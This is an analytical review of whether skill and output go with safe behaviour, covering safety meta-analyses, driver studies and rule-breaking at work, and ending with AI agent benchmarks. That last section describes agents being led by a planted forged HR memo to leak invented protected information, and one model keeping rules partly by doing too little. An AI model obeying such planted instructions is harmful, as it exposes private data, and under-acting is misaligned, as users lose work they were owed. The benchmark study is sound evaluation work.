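In Campbell's theory, every kind of performance depends on knowledge, skill and motivation, so the causes of output and safety can differ only in limited ways. The two may require different knowledge. For example, a press operator needs to know the right feed speed to make good parts, but working safely requires knowing how the ram can injure a hand. Skill may also matter more for output, and motivation more for safety. Finally, a single cause may have opposite effects on the two, as when a bonus for each part increases output but makes work less safe. A firm needs to know which of these differences exist, because if output and safety had the same causes and responded to them in the same way, anything that improved one would improve the other.

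### Causes of compliance and participation

Christian and colleagues combined the results of 90 studies of workplace safety that had appeared by September 2008. In line with Campbell's theory, they expected safe behaviour to correlate more strongly with knowledge and motivation than with safety climate, leadership, personality and job attitudes. The results matched this expectation. The corrected correlation with overall safety behaviour was .61 for knowledge, .57 for motivation, .49 for the individual worker's view of the safety climate, .31 for leadership, .25 for job attitudes and .18 for conscientiousness.

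The table gives the corrected correlations for compliance and participation separately, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Locus of control is the extent to which people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, control what happens to them. A positive figure means people who believe they have more control behave more safely.

| Possible cause | Compliance | Participation |
|---|---|---|
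| Safety knowledge | .60 (.50 to .71) | .61 (.46 to .76) |
| Safety motivation | .44 (.20 to .68) | too few studies |
| Worker's own view of safety climate | .48 (.35 to .61) | .59 (.47 to .70) |
| Leadership | .24 (.18 to .30) | .35 (.27 to .43) |
| Locus of control | .25 (.10 to .41) | .43 (.34 to .51) |
| Work pressure | −.20 (−.28 to −.12) | −.22 (−.32 to −.12) |

Griffin and Neal's model predicts that knowledge matters more for compliance than for participation, but knowledge correlates almost equally with both. The model also predicts that motivation matters more for participation, but this remained untested because too few studies had measured both motivation and participation.

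Climate, leadership and locus of control correlate more strongly with participation, as the theory predicts, but in each case the two confidence intervals overlap. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so it is better to compare each gap with its own standard error, treating the two estimates as independent. The gap for climate is .11, about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The gap for locus of control is .18, about two standard errors, which is borderline. The gap for leadership is about as convincing if the published standard errors are right, but its participation figure comes from only 154 people. Sampling error alone would give that figure a standard error of about .09, not the published .04, and the gap is then little more than one standard error.

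Work pressure, which includes heavy workloads and pressure to take shortcuts, correlates almost equally with both kinds of behaviour. The economists' multitask model suggested that pressure for output would reduce help for colleagues more than it reduced the precautions people take for themselves. The correlations don't show this difference, but they are an imperfect test because compliance also includes following rules that protect other people.

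Together, the results give little reason to think that compliance and participation have different causes. The two may still be worth measuring separately, because their correlation is .46, which means many workers do one much more than the other.

Accident data do little to show whether task performance and safety have different causes. Safety compliance correlates with accidents and injuries at −.14 and safety participation at −.15, so each shares only about 2% of its variance with them. Safety knowledge did not correlate significantly with accidents (−.11), though that estimate comes from only 461 people.

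Safety climate predicts accidents much better across groups (a correlation of −.39) than across individuals (−.14). Christian and colleagues suggest that a climate has more influence when everyone perceives it the same way. The difference also has a statistical explanation: a group's accident total depends less on luck than one worker's does, and the researchers did not correct accident records for unreliability, so the individual correlation would be lower even if climate were equally important at both levels.

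### What the chain of causes leaves out

Christian and colleagues also tested Griffin and Neal's causal chain in a path model, adding conscientiousness as an influence on motivation and accidents as the final outcome. The first version fitted the data poorly, but the fit became acceptable when they added a path from motivation to knowledge, on the reasonable grounds that people who care about safety learn more about it. In this version, motivation has a total effect of .52 on safe behaviour, .23 of it through knowledge, and knowledge has an effect of .41.

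The researchers added the path after seeing the data, so the model needs testing on new data. They also had to take the correlations of conscientiousness with knowledge and motivation from research that was not about safety. In that research, conscientious people were more motivated but no more knowledgeable.

Even the improved model leaves much of the link between climate and behaviour unexplained. Climate's effect on behaviour through knowledge and motivation is .33, but its correlation with behaviour is .49. The Austrian survey of metalworkers had a similar gap, and the same explanations could apply here.

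The gap is wider for conscientiousness. In the model, it reduces accidents only by increasing motivation, which improves behaviour, and the predicted effect is −.03. The observed correlation between conscientiousness and accidents is −.26.

A likely reason is that Christian and colleagues counted studies of cognitive failures, such as lapses of attention, as studies of low conscientiousness. An operator who forgets to close the guard may know the rule and want to follow it. He will probably report on a questionnaire that he follows safety procedures, but the lapse can still injure him. If this is right, errors and violations have partly different causes, and the model, which emphasises motivation, mainly explains violations.

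Most of the evidence also comes from workers' descriptions of themselves. In the analyses of individual workers' views of climate, 92% of the safety measures were self-reports. Christian and colleagues doubt that this inflated the results much, since climate correlated slightly more strongly with official accident records (−.20) than with the accidents workers reported (−.13). But people are more likely to overstate how carefully they work than to forget an injury. For behaviour, the researchers had only one sample based on observers or records to compare with 30 self-reported samples. Its correlation was higher (.88), but one unusual result cannot show whether self-reporting inflated the others.

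Christian and colleagues left out driving, partly because many studies mix driving for work with private driving, so their figures do not cover truckers, who feature heavily in research on pay. More importantly, they did not estimate how safety correlates with task performance, so their 2009 figures do not rule out the possibility that knowledge of hazards and a good safety climate also make people more productive.

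### Speed and safety in the same workers

Wallace and Chen (2006), in *A multilevel integration of personality, climate, self-regulation, and performance*, studied regulatory focus, the way people pursue goals, among 254 employees in 50 work groups. Supervisors rated the employees' productivity and safety. People with a promotion focus concentrate on getting more done, more quickly, while those with a prevention focus concentrate on doing each task correctly and meeting obligations. A person can score high on both. They found that regulatory focus helped explain how climate and conscientiousness were related to productivity and safety.

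*A Multilevel Examination of Occupational Safety* (Wallace, 2004) gives detailed figures for what is probably almost the same sample. Its participants were 251 people who maintained buildings and grounds in the south-eastern United States. They answered questionnaires, and one to three weeks later their supervisors rated how safely and how fast they worked. The correlations below are not corrected for unreliability.

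| Characteristic of the worker or crew | Safety rating | Speed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention focus | .44 | −.23 |
| Promotion focus | −.20 | .30 |
| Dependability | .27 | .07 |
| Striving for achievement | .10 | .06 |
| Crew's safety climate | .26 | −.06 |
| Crew's production climate | −.31 | .13 |

Supervisors distinguished clearly between speed and safety. A two-factor model fitted their ratings much better than a one-factor model, and the two factors correlated at −.17. Even a weak negative correlation is notable, because ratings of different kinds of performance normally correlate positively, partly because of halo. If halo also raised this correlation, the real trade-off between speed and safety was stronger than −.17.

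Prevention and promotion focus each predicted both speed and safety ratings, in opposite directions. They also account for all of the negative correlation between speed and safety. If only the two kinds of focus linked speed with safety, the published correlations would imply a speed-safety correlation of −.17, which is what Wallace found. Speed and safety in this sample therefore seem to share important causes that improve one and harm the other. A firm that saw only the weak correlation might wrongly conclude that it could encourage speed without affecting safety.

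The trade-off is not inevitable, because the two kinds of focus were almost unrelated (.06). A calculation from the same correlations suggests that a worker one standard deviation above average on both kinds of focus would score about 0.23 standard deviations above average for safety and 0.07 above average for speed, without being the safest or the fastest in the crew.

Striving for achievement is an example of a cause whose effects cancel out. Its correlation with speed was only .06, which makes it look irrelevant. But people who strove for achievement had more of both kinds of focus. Multiplying Wallace's coefficients along each route gives

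through promotion focus: 0.24 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06

through prevention focus: 0.32 × (−0.15) ≈ −0.05

The first figure is the speed gained from wanting to get more done, and the second is the speed lost by taking more care. Ambitious workers had more prevention focus, although Wallace had expected them to have less.

Dependability, the other facet of conscientiousness, correlated with safety but hardly at all with speed. This is some evidence against the view that conscientiousness makes people safe by making them good at their jobs in general. However, the supervisors rated speed, not quality, and dependable people may do better work without doing it faster.

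The figures for production climate suggest that pressing a crew for output may do little to speed it up. Crews who thought their supervisor stressed production got clearly lower safety ratings but only slightly higher speed ratings, and the link with speed was not significant once Wallace accounted for the grouping of workers into crews. However, supervisors may press harder when a crew is slow, which would hide some of the benefit of pressing.

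All these results are limited by how close regulatory focus is to the behaviour it is meant to explain. An operator who reports that he concentrates on getting through more work is nearly reporting that he works fast. His supervisor's agreement is evidence that both are describing something real, but it is weaker evidence of why he works that way. The evidence on dependability and climate is numerically weaker but more useful, because a firm can measure these without asking people how they approach their tasks.

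### Easy and difficult tasks

The trade-off may depend on how much attention a task takes. Wallace, Little and Shull (2008), in *The Moderating Effects of Task Complexity on the Relationship Between Regulatory Foci*, give the example of airport security staff, who can be both quick and careful when few passengers are waiting but may have to choose between speed and care on a busy morning. Similarly, an operator might have attention to spare for safety when making simple parts, but none when a new part keeps jamming the press.

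Wallace and colleagues tested this with 151 students who flew an attack helicopter in a computer simulation. After about two hours of training, each student flew a 15-minute mission that was either easy or difficult. The easy mission had flat ground and clear visibility. The difficult one had rougher ground, poorer visibility, more kinds of enemy and moving targets. Students earned production points by destroying enemies, and their safety score depended on avoiding damage to their own helicopter and their allies.

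Production and safety correlated at +.23 when the researchers pooled the two missions. But students did better at both on the easy mission, which by itself creates a positive correlation. When difficulty is held constant, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about .01. Pooling the missions is therefore misleading in the same way as pooling operators from the three metal shops.

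Wallace and colleagues report that promotion focus went with worse safety and prevention focus with lower production on the difficult mission, while both relations were positive on the easy mission. Their regression coefficients support only the conclusion that promotion focus did more harm to safety, and prevention focus did less for production, when the mission was difficult. Neither relation clearly changed direction. Assuming that they coded the missions as −1 and 1, which fits the mean and standard deviation they give, the coefficient of promotion focus for safety was about −.42 on the difficult mission and −.06 on the easy one. The coefficient of prevention focus for production was about .09 on the difficult mission and .49 on the easy one.

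The experiment also has an odd result. The students answered the questionnaire on regulatory focus before the researchers randomly assigned them to missions, so their focus should have been unrelated to their mission. Yet the correlation between prevention focus and type of mission was .45, far higher than chance would normally produce with 151 people. Either the assignment was not random or the table contains a mistake. Until someone repeats the experiment, the effect of difficulty is plausible but not established.

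### Ability and temperament

The US Army's Project A, which separated soldiers' technical proficiency from their personal discipline, also compared the causes of the two. McHenry, Hough and colleagues (1990) gave soldiers in nine jobs many tests of mental ability, perception, coordination, temperament, interests and what they wanted from a job. They reduced the results to 24 scores and related these to five components of performance.

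Tests of mental ability, perception and coordination best predicted how well soldiers did their technical and general tasks, while measures of temperament best predicted extra effort, support for peers and personal discipline. This is more direct evidence than a survey about safety alone, because the researchers studied both kinds of performance in the same people. It also fits Campbell's theory, because ability mainly affects what people know and can do, while temperament mainly affects what they choose to do, and discipline depends more on choice.

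Personal discipline differs from safety compliance, since a soldier can lose marks for discipline by being late or getting into fights. The finding is also only that temperament predicts discipline better than ability does, so ability may still have some effect. But if the pattern carries over to the metal shop, a coordination test would help the owner find operators who make good parts, but would be a poor way to find operators who keep the guard closed.

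Research on personality and safety supports the same conclusion. Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved unsafely less often, while extraverted and neurotic people did so more often. Openness to experience made no difference. Agreeableness explained more of the variation in unsafe behaviour than any other broad trait. Christian and colleagues could not analyse agreeableness because too few studies had measured it.

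Viswesvaran and Ones name mental ability and conscientiousness as the most likely causes of good performance in general, so the fact that agreeableness matters for safety suggests that safety has some causes of its own. Beus and colleagues also found that narrower traits, namely altruism, anger, impulsiveness and sensation seeking, were related to safety behaviour. Some of these have little obvious connection with making parts well. An operator who enjoys taking risks may be just as skilled as a cautious one, and an altruistic operator has an extra reason to close the guard if the cleaner could get hurt.

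Sensation seeking, which is part of extraversion, was more closely related to safety behaviour than extraversion as a whole. A firm that uses personality in hiring would therefore learn more from applicants' appetite for risk than from how sociable they are. But Beus and colleagues found that workers' perceptions of safety climate were a bigger influence than personality, accounting for most of the explained variation in safety behaviour.

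Agreeable people may also take a kinder view of their managers, so some of the apparent effect of climate could be the effect of agreeableness. A better comparison would measure climate by the average opinion of an operator's colleagues, leaving out his own.

### Which way the causes run

Only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues combined were longitudinal studies in real workplaces. The others mostly measured causes and behaviour at the same time so, as in the Austrian and Italian surveys, following the rules may make workers care about safety rather than the reverse. Accidents may also worsen the safety climate, because workers who see a colleague injured may decide that management does not care about safety.

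Christian and colleagues think reverse causation is possible for motivation but can be ruled out for lasting traits such as conscientiousness. They are probably right about the traits themselves, since an accident is unlikely to change someone's character, but reverse causation is harder to rule out for questionnaires about traits. A worker who has recently been hurt may remember more lapses of attention and describe himself as more careless or anxious than he would have before the accident.

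Measuring the supposed cause first helps, but it is not enough. Suppose motivation has no effect on compliance, but the two correlate at .44, as in the 2009 meta-analysis, because compliance affects motivation. Suppose also that compliance is fairly stable, with a correlation of .70 from one year to the next. Motivation this year will then correlate with compliance next year at

0.44 × 0.70 ≈ 0.31

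A researcher could mistake this for evidence that motivation improves compliance. To avoid this mistake, they have to measure compliance in both years and test whether motivation predicts the change, which in this example it would not. They should also test whether compliance predicts a later change in motivation, because both effects may be present.

Some of the longitudinal evidence meets this standard. Parker and colleagues found that supportive supervision predicted safer work 18 months later, after controlling for how safely people worked at the start. This makes it less likely that supervisors were more supportive of workers who were already careful. It does not rule out a third influence, such as a new manager who chose better supervisors and also bought better equipment.

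Wallace and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Zohar in which safety improved when leaders talked to their subordinates about known safety issues. Because the study set out to change what supervisors did, it is better evidence that leadership affects safety than any correlation in the 2009 meta-analysis. Zohar did not examine whether the conversations gave workers more of a prevention focus. If they did, then judging by Wallace's figures, the workers may also have slowed down.

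## Whether skilled workers are safer workers

A skilled press operator puts his hand in the wrong place less often than a clumsy one, but he is not necessarily safer. Closing a guard takes no great skill, and an operator who trusts himself to keep his hands clear may see less reason to do it. Much of the research on this question is about driving, because the authorities keep records of both crashes and offences.

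### Racing drivers on ordinary roads

Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, compared holders of national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America with other drivers of the same age and sex. In each of three states, the racing drivers had more crashes per driver on ordinary roads. They also had more speeding, other moving and non-moving violations. The results cast considerable doubt on the idea of a "Master Driver's License", which the American road safety regulator was seriously considering at the time.

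*Driver behavior* (Evans, 2004) reports that the racing drivers did worse in all 12 comparisons, usually by a considerable amount. The comparisons are not independent, because each driver's record counts towards four of them. Only three, one per state, concern crashes. Even if racing drivers were no different from anyone else, they would do worse in all three about one time in eight, so the size of the gaps matters more than their consistency.

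The racing drivers also drove more, by their own estimates. Someone who drives 30% further than another driver should have about 30% more crashes a year, even if he is equally safe per mile. Evans reports that the extra distance did not explain all the difference. Distance is only a rough measure of exposure, though, since a mile on a wet road at night is more dangerous than a mile on a dry road in daylight.

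Self-selection is harder to rule out. Racing may teach people skills that they then use to drive more aggressively, or it may attract people who already took risks. Evans accepts that the records cannot distinguish between these explanations, though he thinks it improbable that the racing drivers would have crashed even more without their training. On this evidence, an employer choosing a driver should not treat a racing licence as a sign of safety under either explanation. The cause matters more when an employer is deciding whether to send existing drivers on a course, because only the first explanation implies that the course could do harm.

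More recent evidence does not suggest that motor sport mainly attracts reckless people. Heesch and Ng (2017), in *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and collisions*, surveyed 3,050 Australians who took part in motor sport. On average, they had slightly positive attitudes to speeding but reported little risky or aggressive driving and little general appetite for risk. In the previous five years, 31% had committed a driving offence and 17% had been the driver in a collision, though the survey did not ask who was at fault. The answers were self-reported, and the survey was carried out for motor sport organisations and a motoring club, so respondents may have wanted to make a good impression.

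### What drivers do with extra skill

Evans distinguishes driver performance, which is what a driver can do, from driver behaviour, which is what he does. The supermarket checkout study found a similar gap. The gap matters in driving because drivers choose how difficult to make the task. A driver who becomes more skilled can use the extra skill to leave a wider margin for error, or to drive faster, overtake in tighter gaps or talk on the phone.

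Speed alone can use up the benefit of skill. When Swedish roads had their speed limits changed, the number of crashes varied roughly with a power of the average speed:

new rate / old rate = (new speed / old speed)ᴾ

Evans gives *P* as 2 for all crashes, 3 for crashes with serious injuries and 4 for fatal crashes. Suppose a skilled driver has 20% fewer crashes of every kind than an average driver at the same speed, but drives 10% faster. Compared with the average driver, he has

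all crashes: 0.8 × 1.1² ≈ 0.97

serious-injury crashes: 0.8 × 1.1³ ≈ 1.06

fatal crashes: 0.8 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.17

This driver has slightly fewer crashes but 17% more fatal ones, so if he judges himself by how often he crashes, he will think he is a little safer than average. The formula describes whole roads, so applying it to one driver is only an illustration. Australian studies that compared individual cars found that risk rose even more steeply with speed, although people who speed may also be less safe in other ways.

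Better equipment can have the same effect as better skill. Evans reports that antilock brakes did not improve safety in the way their strong test-track results suggested, and were associated with a large increase in rollover risk. He suspects that a driver who has learned skid control may look for chances to use it in traffic. If training halves the chance that a skid ends in a crash, but the driver takes icy bends fast enough to skid three times as often, these crashes will increase by 50%. Williams and O'Neill also caution against assuming that crash-avoidance courses will reduce crashes.

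The best evidence that skill improves safety comes from drivers who cannot choose their own pace. Evans reports that crash rates among bus and tram drivers in Helsinki correlated strongly with scores on a series of performance tests. The drivers' crash rates were also stable over long periods between 1947 and 1973, so the differences between them were not just luck. A bus driver has to keep to a timetable, so he has little use for extra skill except to drive more smoothly and safely. Differences in exposure are also less of a problem than with racing drivers, because the employer decides how much people drive, although some routes are presumably more dangerous than others.

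The Helsinki result suggests that skill improves safety where someone else fixes the pace and difficulty of the work, so it is a good reason not to conclude that skill is irrelevant to safety or usually makes people reckless. Evans expects skill to make airline pilots safer too. A press operator has more control over his work than a bus driver but less than a private motorist. The foreman decides which parts the operator makes, but an operator on piece rates largely decides how fast to make them. In the European survey of piece rates, the link between piece rates and injury was stronger among manual workers who could set their own pace, which is consistent with this.

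### Driving skill and safety skill

Drivers rate themselves on the Driver Skill Inventory, which Lajunen and Summala introduced in 1995. It separates perceptual-motor skills, such as controlling the car and reacting fast, from safety skills, such as driving carefully and staying calm when other people are irritating. The safety skills depend partly on what a driver chooses to do. One of them is "conforming to the speed limits", which most drivers can do if they want to.

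For *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers*, Lajunen, Sullman and Gaygısız (2022) sent this questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 young Finnish drivers and received 1,058 replies. The drivers also reported how often they had made errors, such as misjudging a gap, and how often they had lapses of attention or memory. They reported both aggressive violations and ordinary ones, such as speeding.

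The table gives the published correlations. The middle column is calculated from them and adjusts for the driver's sex and lifetime mileage, because men and experienced drivers rated their own handling of the car more highly and committed more violations.

| Behaviour | Perceptual-motor skill | The same, allowing for sex and mileage | Safety skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −.13 | −.17 | −.26 |
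| Lapses | −.23 | −.18 | −.12 |
| Ordinary violations | .30 | .20 | −.60 |
| Aggressive violations | .34 | .27 | −.51 |

Drivers who thought they handled a car well reported fewer errors and lapses but more violations. The correlations were modest but remained after adjustment for sex and mileage. A single score for bad driving would have combined these opposite relations and might have shown almost no correlation with self-rated skill.

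Drivers' self-ratings of perceptual-motor skill and safety skill correlated at −.26. This may be partly because the questionnaire asks people for the strong and weak points of their own driving, which encourages them to rate one skill against another. Safety skill and ordinary violations correlated at −.60, probably in part because both scales ask about speeding.

The bigger difficulty is that a self-rating measures confidence as well as skill. A young man who thinks he handles a car superbly may be wrong, and may not notice his errors. The Finnish survey is therefore better evidence that confident drivers break more rules than it is that skilled drivers do. The racing drivers had shown some skill by earning a competition licence, but their records do not show how confident they were. Each kind of evidence makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, but neither measures skill and confidence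 separately in the same people.

An earlier survey of 404 Australian and Finnish drivers, *Cross-cultural differences in drivers' self-assessments of their perceptual-motor and safety skills* (Lajunen, Corry and colleagues, 1998), also asked about accidents. Self-rated safety skill predicted drivers' accidents, penalties and usual speed, while self-rated perceptual-motor skill predicted only their penalties. Perhaps drivers who rated their perceptual-motor skill highly made fewer errors but broke more rules, and the two effects on accidents cancelled out. Accidents are also so rare that a survey of this size could easily miss a real effect. Drivers who wanted to make a good impression rated their safety skill higher, and may also have admitted to fewer accidents.

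### Confidence and rule-breaking at work

Research in the oil industry also links confidence in one's own skill with breaking rules. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016), in *Bending The Rules*, describe a study of 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea installations. Four factors together predicted 64% of the variance in how much people violated procedures:

- expecting to have to bend the rules to get the work done
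- "powerfulness", or feeling able and experienced enough to work without following procedures slavishly
- seeing opportunities for short cuts or better methods
- poor planning of the work

Good intentions, close supervision and the threat of punishment were poor predictors. All four factors together account for the 64%, so it does not show how much powerfulness contributes. Expecting to break a rule is so close to breaking it that this factor may account for much of the total. Powerfulness, like the Finnish drivers' ratings, reflects how competent people feel, and an incompetent worker can feel competent too.

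In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, writes that the people most likely to break rules tend to be young men with a high opinion of their own skill. They may be quite experienced and not especially prone to error, but they are more likely to have had accidents. If he is right, a foreman who watches only for clumsiness will miss some of the workers most likely to get hurt.

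James Reason lists the chance to show skill among the benefits that people see in breaking a rule. Ships' officers, for example, sometimes show how well they handle their ship by steering closer to another vessel than they should, and this has contributed to several collisions. Skill, or a belief in it, is part of the reason for this violation, since an officer who doubted his ability would presumably keep his distance.

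His account of British Rail's shunters, who coupled wagons together, shows that confidence is not the only cause. The rule book prohibited them from standing between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. But the shackle was sometimes too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only as the wagons met, so the only immediate way to do the job was to stand in the gap. Some shunters then found it easier to work this way in general, and it became a habit. In British Rail's last years, buffers crushed several shunters to death.

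Working like this takes good timing, and a skilled shunter could do it thousands of times without harm. Reason explains the deaths by arguing that a violation need not hurt anyone by itself, but an error made during one can be fatal. Suppose a very skilled shunter makes a fatal slip only once in every 100,000 couplings, and couples ten pairs of wagons this way on each of 220 shifts a year. His chance of being killed is about 2% in any one year, but about 36% over 20 years.

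The job itself may matter as much as the worker's attitude. Hudson and colleagues also describe an offshore study that sorted people by whether they minded breaking rules and whether they had recently done so. Of those who did not mind, 47% had recently broken a rule, compared with 39% of those who disliked doing it. The published percentages fit a sample of only 71 people, in which a gap of this size could easily be chance. Even so, many people who disliked breaking rules had recently broken one, as a careful shunter with a short shackle might.

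There is less evidence about other kinds of expert work. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* (2008) examines deliberate departures from protocol in anaesthetics by observing and interviewing 23 consultants (senior doctors). It confirms that experts also depart from protocol, but it cannot show whether they do so more or less often than beginners, because all the participants were consultants. Some of the departures may have been sensible adaptations of a bad rule.

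Skill should matter more in surgery, because much of the danger is in the technical work itself. A surgeon who stitches badly can harm a patient while following every rule. Skilled surgeons should therefore have fewer complications, at least with similar patients, though a hospital that gives its best surgeon the hardest cases may see the opposite in its raw figures. But a low complication rate would not show that the surgeon always washes his hands or lets a nurse finish the safety checklist, so the hospital would have to check these separately.

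### Fewer errors, more violations

If skill reduces errors but not violations, its effect on injuries depends on how the two combine. A worker's risk of injury is roughly the number of errors he makes multiplied by the chance that an error hurts him. Skill reduces the number of errors, but breaking a safety rule often increases the chance that an error causes injury. As before, suppose tying back the guard multiplies the risk by ten. Suppose also that a skilled operator makes a quarter as many errors as a novice.

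| Operator | Guard closed | Guard tied back |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 10 |
| Skilled | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A skilled operator who ties his guard back is safer than a novice who does the same. But he is two and a half times as likely to be injured as a novice who keeps the guard closed, and ten times as likely as he would be with his own guard closed. His skill would have to prevent nine out of ten of the errors a novice makes to compensate for the open guard.

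An operator's skill reduces only his own errors. Hudson and colleagues point out that people who break a rule nearly always assume that everyone else will do the right thing. If a colleague starts the press at the wrong moment, an operator reaching past an open guard may not have time to react, however quick he is.

The same arithmetic explains how new workers could have more injuries while breaking fewer rules. Suppose that 10% of novices and 60% of skilled operators tie back their guards. The average risk, on the scale used in the table, is then

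novices: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

skilled operators: 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.6

The skilled group has about 16% fewer injuries, although its members are six times as likely to tie back a guard. A firm that compared only injuries might focus its safety checks on newcomers, even though newcomers would benefit more from practice and experienced staff would leave guards open more often. In a real factory, newcomers may also get the worst machines or the least popular tasks, which would raise their injury rate for reasons unrelated to skill. Some newcomers may also break rules without knowing it.

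Lajunen, Sullman and Gaygısız cite research in which drivers reported more violations as they gained experience, while their errors fell rapidly and then levelled off. They also cite studies in which young drivers' risk of crashing fell faster with experience than with age, so the drop in errors appears to outweigh the rise in violations in the first years of driving. Practice also teaches drivers where danger lies. In one study that Lajunen and colleagues review, experienced drivers slowed down more in fog than beginners did, and in another they looked around more on difficult stretches of road. This knowledge may improve both skill and caution, which is a reason to expect some experienced workers to be more careful than beginners.

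After the first few years of experience, violations may matter more than errors. Hudson and colleagues cite a survey of 1,656 drivers in which self-reported violations predicted accidents after researchers allowed for age, sex and exposure, but errors and lapses did not. The survey could have missed an effect of errors, because a questionnaire measures them less accurately than violations. People know when they are speeding, but they may never notice that they misjudged another car's speed.

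### How many of the most skilled workers are unsafe

Suppose that the metal shop wants its most skilled operators to train newcomers, and that skilled operators do tend to be more compliant. The number of unsafe trainers it would choose depends on the correlation between skill and compliance. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of *r*, the chance that an operator whose skill is *x* standard deviations above average will be below the median for compliance is

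Φ(−rx / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Averaging this over everyone in the top tenth for skill gives the second column of the table. The third column shows how many of the same people are in the bottom tenth for compliance.

| Correlation between skill and compliance | Below the median for compliance | In the bottom tenth for compliance |
|---|---|---|
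| −.26 | 68% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| .3 | 29% | 3% |
| .5 | 16% | 0.7% |

If skill and compliance had a correlation of .3, about three of the ten most skilled operators in a workforce of 100 would be less compliant than the typical operator. Even with a correlation of .5, which would be high for two kinds of work behaviour, one or two would be. The first row uses the correlation between the young Finnish drivers' ratings of their own perceptual-motor and safety skills. It illustrates what could happen if confidence and caution were opposed, but it is not an estimate for factories. The racing drivers' records don't provide an estimate either, because they compare the average offences of two groups and do not measure how skill and compliance vary from person to person.

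The third column is more encouraging. With a correlation of .3, many skilled operators are still somewhat below the median, but the share in the bottom tenth falls from 10% to 3%. How much this should reassure the owner depends on how the injuries happen. If most of them involve a few operators who hardly ever close their guards, choosing trainers by skill would avoid most of the danger. But if someone could lose a hand because a guard is occasionally left open, the three below-median operators are still a problem, and the owner would have to check their guards before letting them teach anyone.

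## Whether AI agents that complete tasks also keep to the rules

A firm that uses AI agents can record their completion rate as easily as the metal shop counts parts, because a program can check whether a report exists or a refund went through. Checking whether an agent kept to the rules is harder, because someone has to know what it did along the way. Tests of agents give little reason to think that a high completion rate is a sign of safe work, although some of the most striking results depend a good deal on how researchers designed or scored the test.

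### Agents that finish the job unsafely

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turns 76 ordinary office tasks into 328 test cases by planting something in each that is meant to lead the agent into unsafe behaviour. In one case, the agent has to write a manual, and its folder contains a memo written as if it had the human resources department's authority, along with a table of invented protected information. The run counts as unsafe if the agent puts that information in the manual or an email, or emails an unauthorised address.

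Each agent consisted of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and permissions. Zhou and colleagues combined five models with four harnesses and ran each of the 20 resulting agents once on every case. They checked separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had worked safely.

| Safety verdict | Runs | Completed runs | Completion rate |
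|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,461 | 4,344 | 97.38% |
| Safe | 1,971 | 1,794 | 91.02% |
| Inconclusive | 128 | 11 | 8.59% |
| All runs | 6,560 | 6,149 | 93.73% |

Of the runs that the agents completed, 70.65% were unsafe, and a manager who checked only whether the work was finished would have accepted them.

Every case contained a trap, so this does not mean that agents work unsafely seven times in ten in ordinary use. Many of the unsafe runs also look more like errors than violations. An agent that obeys a forged memo resembles a machine operator who ties back a safety guard because he believes a forged notice from the foreman.

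A safe verdict is also weak evidence that the agent was careful. The records showed the agent recognising the risk and acting against it in only 356 of the 1,971 safe runs. In another 543, the records did not confirm that the agent had come across the planted material.

### Whether the test cases explain the gap

The completion rate for all the runs that were not unsafe is

(1,794 + 11) / (1,971 + 128) ≈ 86%

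This is 11 percentage points lower than the rate for unsafe runs. The difference might mean that breaking rules helps agents finish, as tying back the guard helps the operator make more parts.

Almost half of the gap comes from the inconclusive runs, and leaving them out reduces it to about six points. A run was inconclusive if it triggered no unsafe signal and its records were too incomplete to judge. In 97 of the 128 inconclusive runs, the system failed to export the agent's output, so most of these runs left no finished work. Failed runs that triggered an unsafe signal stayed in the unsafe group.

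The test cases may explain some of the rest. An agent that never writes the manual cannot put protected information in it, so failing at the task makes some unsafe verdicts impossible. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of the violation in the finished work in 82% of unsafe runs using their main tracing method, and in 34% using a stricter one. But violations in the finished work cannot be the whole explanation, because the 818 unsafe runs with no such evidence under the main method had a completion rate of 99%, slightly higher than that of the other unsafe runs.

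A broader version of the same explanation is still plausible. An agent that gets further through its work opens more files and takes more actions, so it has more chances to do something unsafe. Running the same agents on the 76 tasks without the planted material would help show which runs would have failed anyway.

Nearly all of the observed 11-point gap between unsafe runs and the rest comes from differences between runs of the same agent, not from some agents being both more capable and less safe than others. If safety and completion were unrelated within each of the 20 agents, the gap calculated from each agent's published totals would be only about 0.7 points.

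Adding up the results for each model across the four harnesses shows how little completion reveals about safety.

| Model | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 61% | 92% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 49% | 91% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus completed almost the same share of their tasks, but Gemini's runs were unsafe far more often. Across the 20 agents, the correlation between the unsafe rate and the completion rate is .36. That correlation could easily be due to chance, especially as the agents are built on just five models.

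### Agents that comply by doing too little

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) found that the model that best avoided forbidden behaviour was among the worst at completing tasks. Researchers at the software company Salesforce tested 16 models on 555 business tasks, such as transferring money and handling customers' complaints. In 165 of these tasks, the agent was forbidden to do certain things, such as use another customer's details or change a protected record. Nemotron Super 3 120B kept to all the prohibitions in 95.2% of those 165 tasks, the highest rate of any model, but ranked 14th for overall success. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked first for overall success, kept to them in 92.1%.

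The difference between 95.2% and 92.1% is only five tasks, so it may be due to chance. Nemotron Super also used its tools less than any other model, about twice per task, and was the most likely to fail by not taking the actions a task required. A model that takes fewer actions has fewer chances to break a rule.

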